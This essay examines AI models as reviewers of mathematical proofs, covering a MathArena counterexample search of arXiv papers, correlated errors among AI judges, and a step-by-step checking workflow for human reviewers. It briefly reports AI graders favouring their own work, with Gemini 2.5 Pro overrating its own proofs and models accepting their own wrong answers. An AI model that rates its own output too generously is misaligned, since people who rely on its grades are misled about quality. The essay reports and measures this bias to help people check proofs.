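In October 2026, MathArena, a project that tests AI on mathematics, published a large search for counterexamples to theorems in recent arXiv papers. GPT-6.1 Sol extracted the main theorems and looked for explicit counterexamples, which the team then had verified and sorted by severity. Co-author Tim Gehrunger describes the study in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026).

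| Most serious finding | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 5.95% | 1.46% |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| Edge: a literal gap, but the intention is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| No counterexample | 35.67% | 60.58% |

Major errors appeared in 39 of the older papers and only two of the newer ones. With so few cases, the exact size of the drop is uncertain. But the share of papers with minor errors also fell by almost half, from 200 of 656 to 22 of 137, so the change probably isn't just chance.

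The edge and minor categories show that searching for counterexamples can catch some slips by post-rigorous authors. If an expert forgets to exclude n = 1 from a theorem, a counterexample at n = 1 exposes the omission even though the main argument is sound. However, *K2-Horizon* points out that MathArena examined only the papers' main results. A false lemma can go unnoticed if the theorem it supports is true.

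Gehrunger thinks a likely reason for the drop is that some authors now check their papers with AI before posting them and fix the errors it finds. He adds that newer papers are partly AI-generated, and models may be worse at detecting errors in AI-written arguments. In August and September, more than a quarter of arXiv papers acknowledged AI use.

The second explanation probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Suppose a quarter of the newer papers were AI-written and the model missed all their major errors. If the other papers had errors at the old rate, the overall rate would fall only from 5.95 to about 4.5 per cent. For it to fall to 1.46 per cent, about three-quarters of the papers would have to be AI-written. Also, a counterexample disproves the theorem itself, so a persuasive proof should matter less here than in a search for wrong steps.

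Newer papers should contain fewer major errors than older ones if authors are fixing them, but about as many if the model can't detect them. Specialists could test which explanation is right by checking the main theorems of, say, 100 newer papers in which GPT-6.1 Sol found no major error. If about 4.5 per cent of these papers had hidden major errors, the chance that all 100 were sound would be about 1 per cent. The specialists should also check a sample of older papers, because the model probably missed errors in those too.

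A drop in real errors would not prove that AI checks caused it, since AI may also help authors write more accurate papers. A direct test would compare each paper's last draft before the author's AI check with the version posted afterwards. If the checks lead authors to remove errors, the same error search should find many more in the drafts than in the posted versions.

To test whether AI-written errors are harder to see, researchers could collect proofs of false theorems, some written by people and some by several AI models, in which specialists have confirmed the errors. The two groups should be similar in subject, length and severity of error. Several AI reviewers would then check all the proofs with the authorship hidden. *Verification Mirage* (2026) used a comparable design for questions about medical images. Six models judged their own and one another's wrong answers, and each was more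 likely to accept its own. In mathematics, if GPT-6.1 Sol missed mainly errors by other OpenAI models, the cause would probably be a shared blind spot. If it missed errors by all the AI authors, their way of writing would be a better explanation.

This experiment should use errors the authors actually made. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) notes that a verifier can be excellent at finding random errors and still miss those a particular model tends to make.

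### Do AI reviewers make independent mistakes?

If three reviewers each miss 20 per cent of fatal errors and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss a given fatal error 0.8 per cent of the time. If they always miss the same errors, the second and third reviewers will catch nothing the first missed.

Grayzel's results allow a rough test of whether AI judges make independent mistakes. Three judges graded 1,000 proofs, of which human graders had failed 659. Individually, the judges wrongly passed about 10, 18 and 28 per cent of those 659. If their mistakes were independent, all three would have wrongly passed the same proof about three times, but this happened 45 times. Part of the excess comes from the grading scale. The judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, and the human graders had given 32 of the 45 proofs a 4 or 5, so a judge that rated a proof as mostly right had to round up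 to a pass. The other 13 are still more than we would expect from independent mistakes.

Requiring all three judges to agree still helped. When a majority passed a proof, the human graders agreed 74.4 per cent of the time, and this rose to 85.5 per cent when all three passed it. The human graders had still failed about one in seven of the proofs that all three judges passed.

There is more evidence from outside mathematics. If r is the average correlation between the judges' errors, a standard formula says that k judges provide as much evidence as

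k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent ones. When r is 0 this is k, and when r is 1 it is 1. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges had an average correlation of 0.206 and so were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth fewer than five. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.391, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent mistakes would have produced less than one such case.

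Using models from different developers only partly reduces the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that judges still shared errors when they differed in model family, prompt style or training seed. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the findings of two reviews overlapped by 52.2 per cent when the same model wrote both, and by 37 to 46 per cent when different models did. A different model therefore tends to add more new findings than a second run of the same one, but this overlap does not measure how often both reviews miss an error.

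Proof graders may also overrate proofs by models like themselves. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro overrated its own proofs by an average of 1.42 points but underrated o3's by 0.09. However, o3 underrated its own proofs by 0.37 points.

Checking a proof repeatedly with the same model soon stops catching more errors. Suppose a model misses 30 per cent of fatal errors on average. If every run had an independent 30 per cent chance of missing any given error, eight runs would almost never all miss it. But if the model always misses one error in ten, and has about a 22 per cent chance per run of missing each of the others, the average is still 30 per cent, and about 10 per cent of the errors will go undetected whether it runs eight times or 80.

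In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026), Najib Idrissi, a mathematician at Université Paris Cité, describes how he uses AI reviewers. He gives a promising argument to two or three other models, asks them what is wrong with it, and then reads it critically himself. He finds their objections useful but does not treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

Specific objections are useful even when the reviewers' mistakes are closely correlated, because a person can check each objection. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (2026), Alonso Castillo-Ramirez of the University of Guadalajara reports using AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged mistakes in five, and all five were real. One was in his own paper, where the proof of a theorem was wrong but the theorem still seemed to hold. He could check a concrete counterexample in minutes, but he warns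 that a paper may still be wrong even if the AI finds nothing.

### A practical order of use

1. Ask for a counterexample, giving the AI reviewer the theorem without the proof so that the argument can't influence it. Let it run code on small and extreme cases. Do the same for the most important lemmas, and check any counterexample by hand.
2. In a new conversation, ask for every error in the proof. For each one, the AI reviewer should quote the line, explain why it fails and say which later steps need it.
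3. Repeat this with a model from another developer, preferably not the one whose model wrote the proof. Then make narrower requests, such as checking only the cited theorems, only the definitions or only the boundary cases.
4. Combine the objections into one list without counting votes. An objection that only one model raises may be the correct one.
5. Check each objection personally and decide whether it is a false alarm, a repairable error, a fatal error or still open.
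6. Ask for a grade only if there is a trusted reference solution. Grades are most useful for sorting a large number of proofs, and a high one is no reason to skip the earlier checks.

Anyone who reviews many proofs should also test the AI reviewer on proofs that the same author model wrote earlier and in which specialists have already identified the errors. The test should include some correct proofs, because otherwise a reviewer that rejects everything would get a perfect score.

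A person still has to confirm that the theorem says what its author claims, that the cited results exist, and that the main idea works. Idrissi is especially wary of plausible passages in which an extra hypothesis slips in, a theorem is used outside its proper setting, or the author calls a construction natural without checking the required compatibility. Definitions need particular care because *GTBench* (2026), a test of proofs in graph theory, found signs that its AI judge had trouble detecting subtle errors in them.

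The human reviewer should also check some steps that no AI reviewer flagged. In the earlier example of a 200-step proof with one false step, suppose the AI reviewers flag ten steps, with a 60 per cent chance that the false one is among them. A human reviewer who has time to check 40 steps, and checks those ten and 30 others at random, has about a 66 per cent chance of finding the error.
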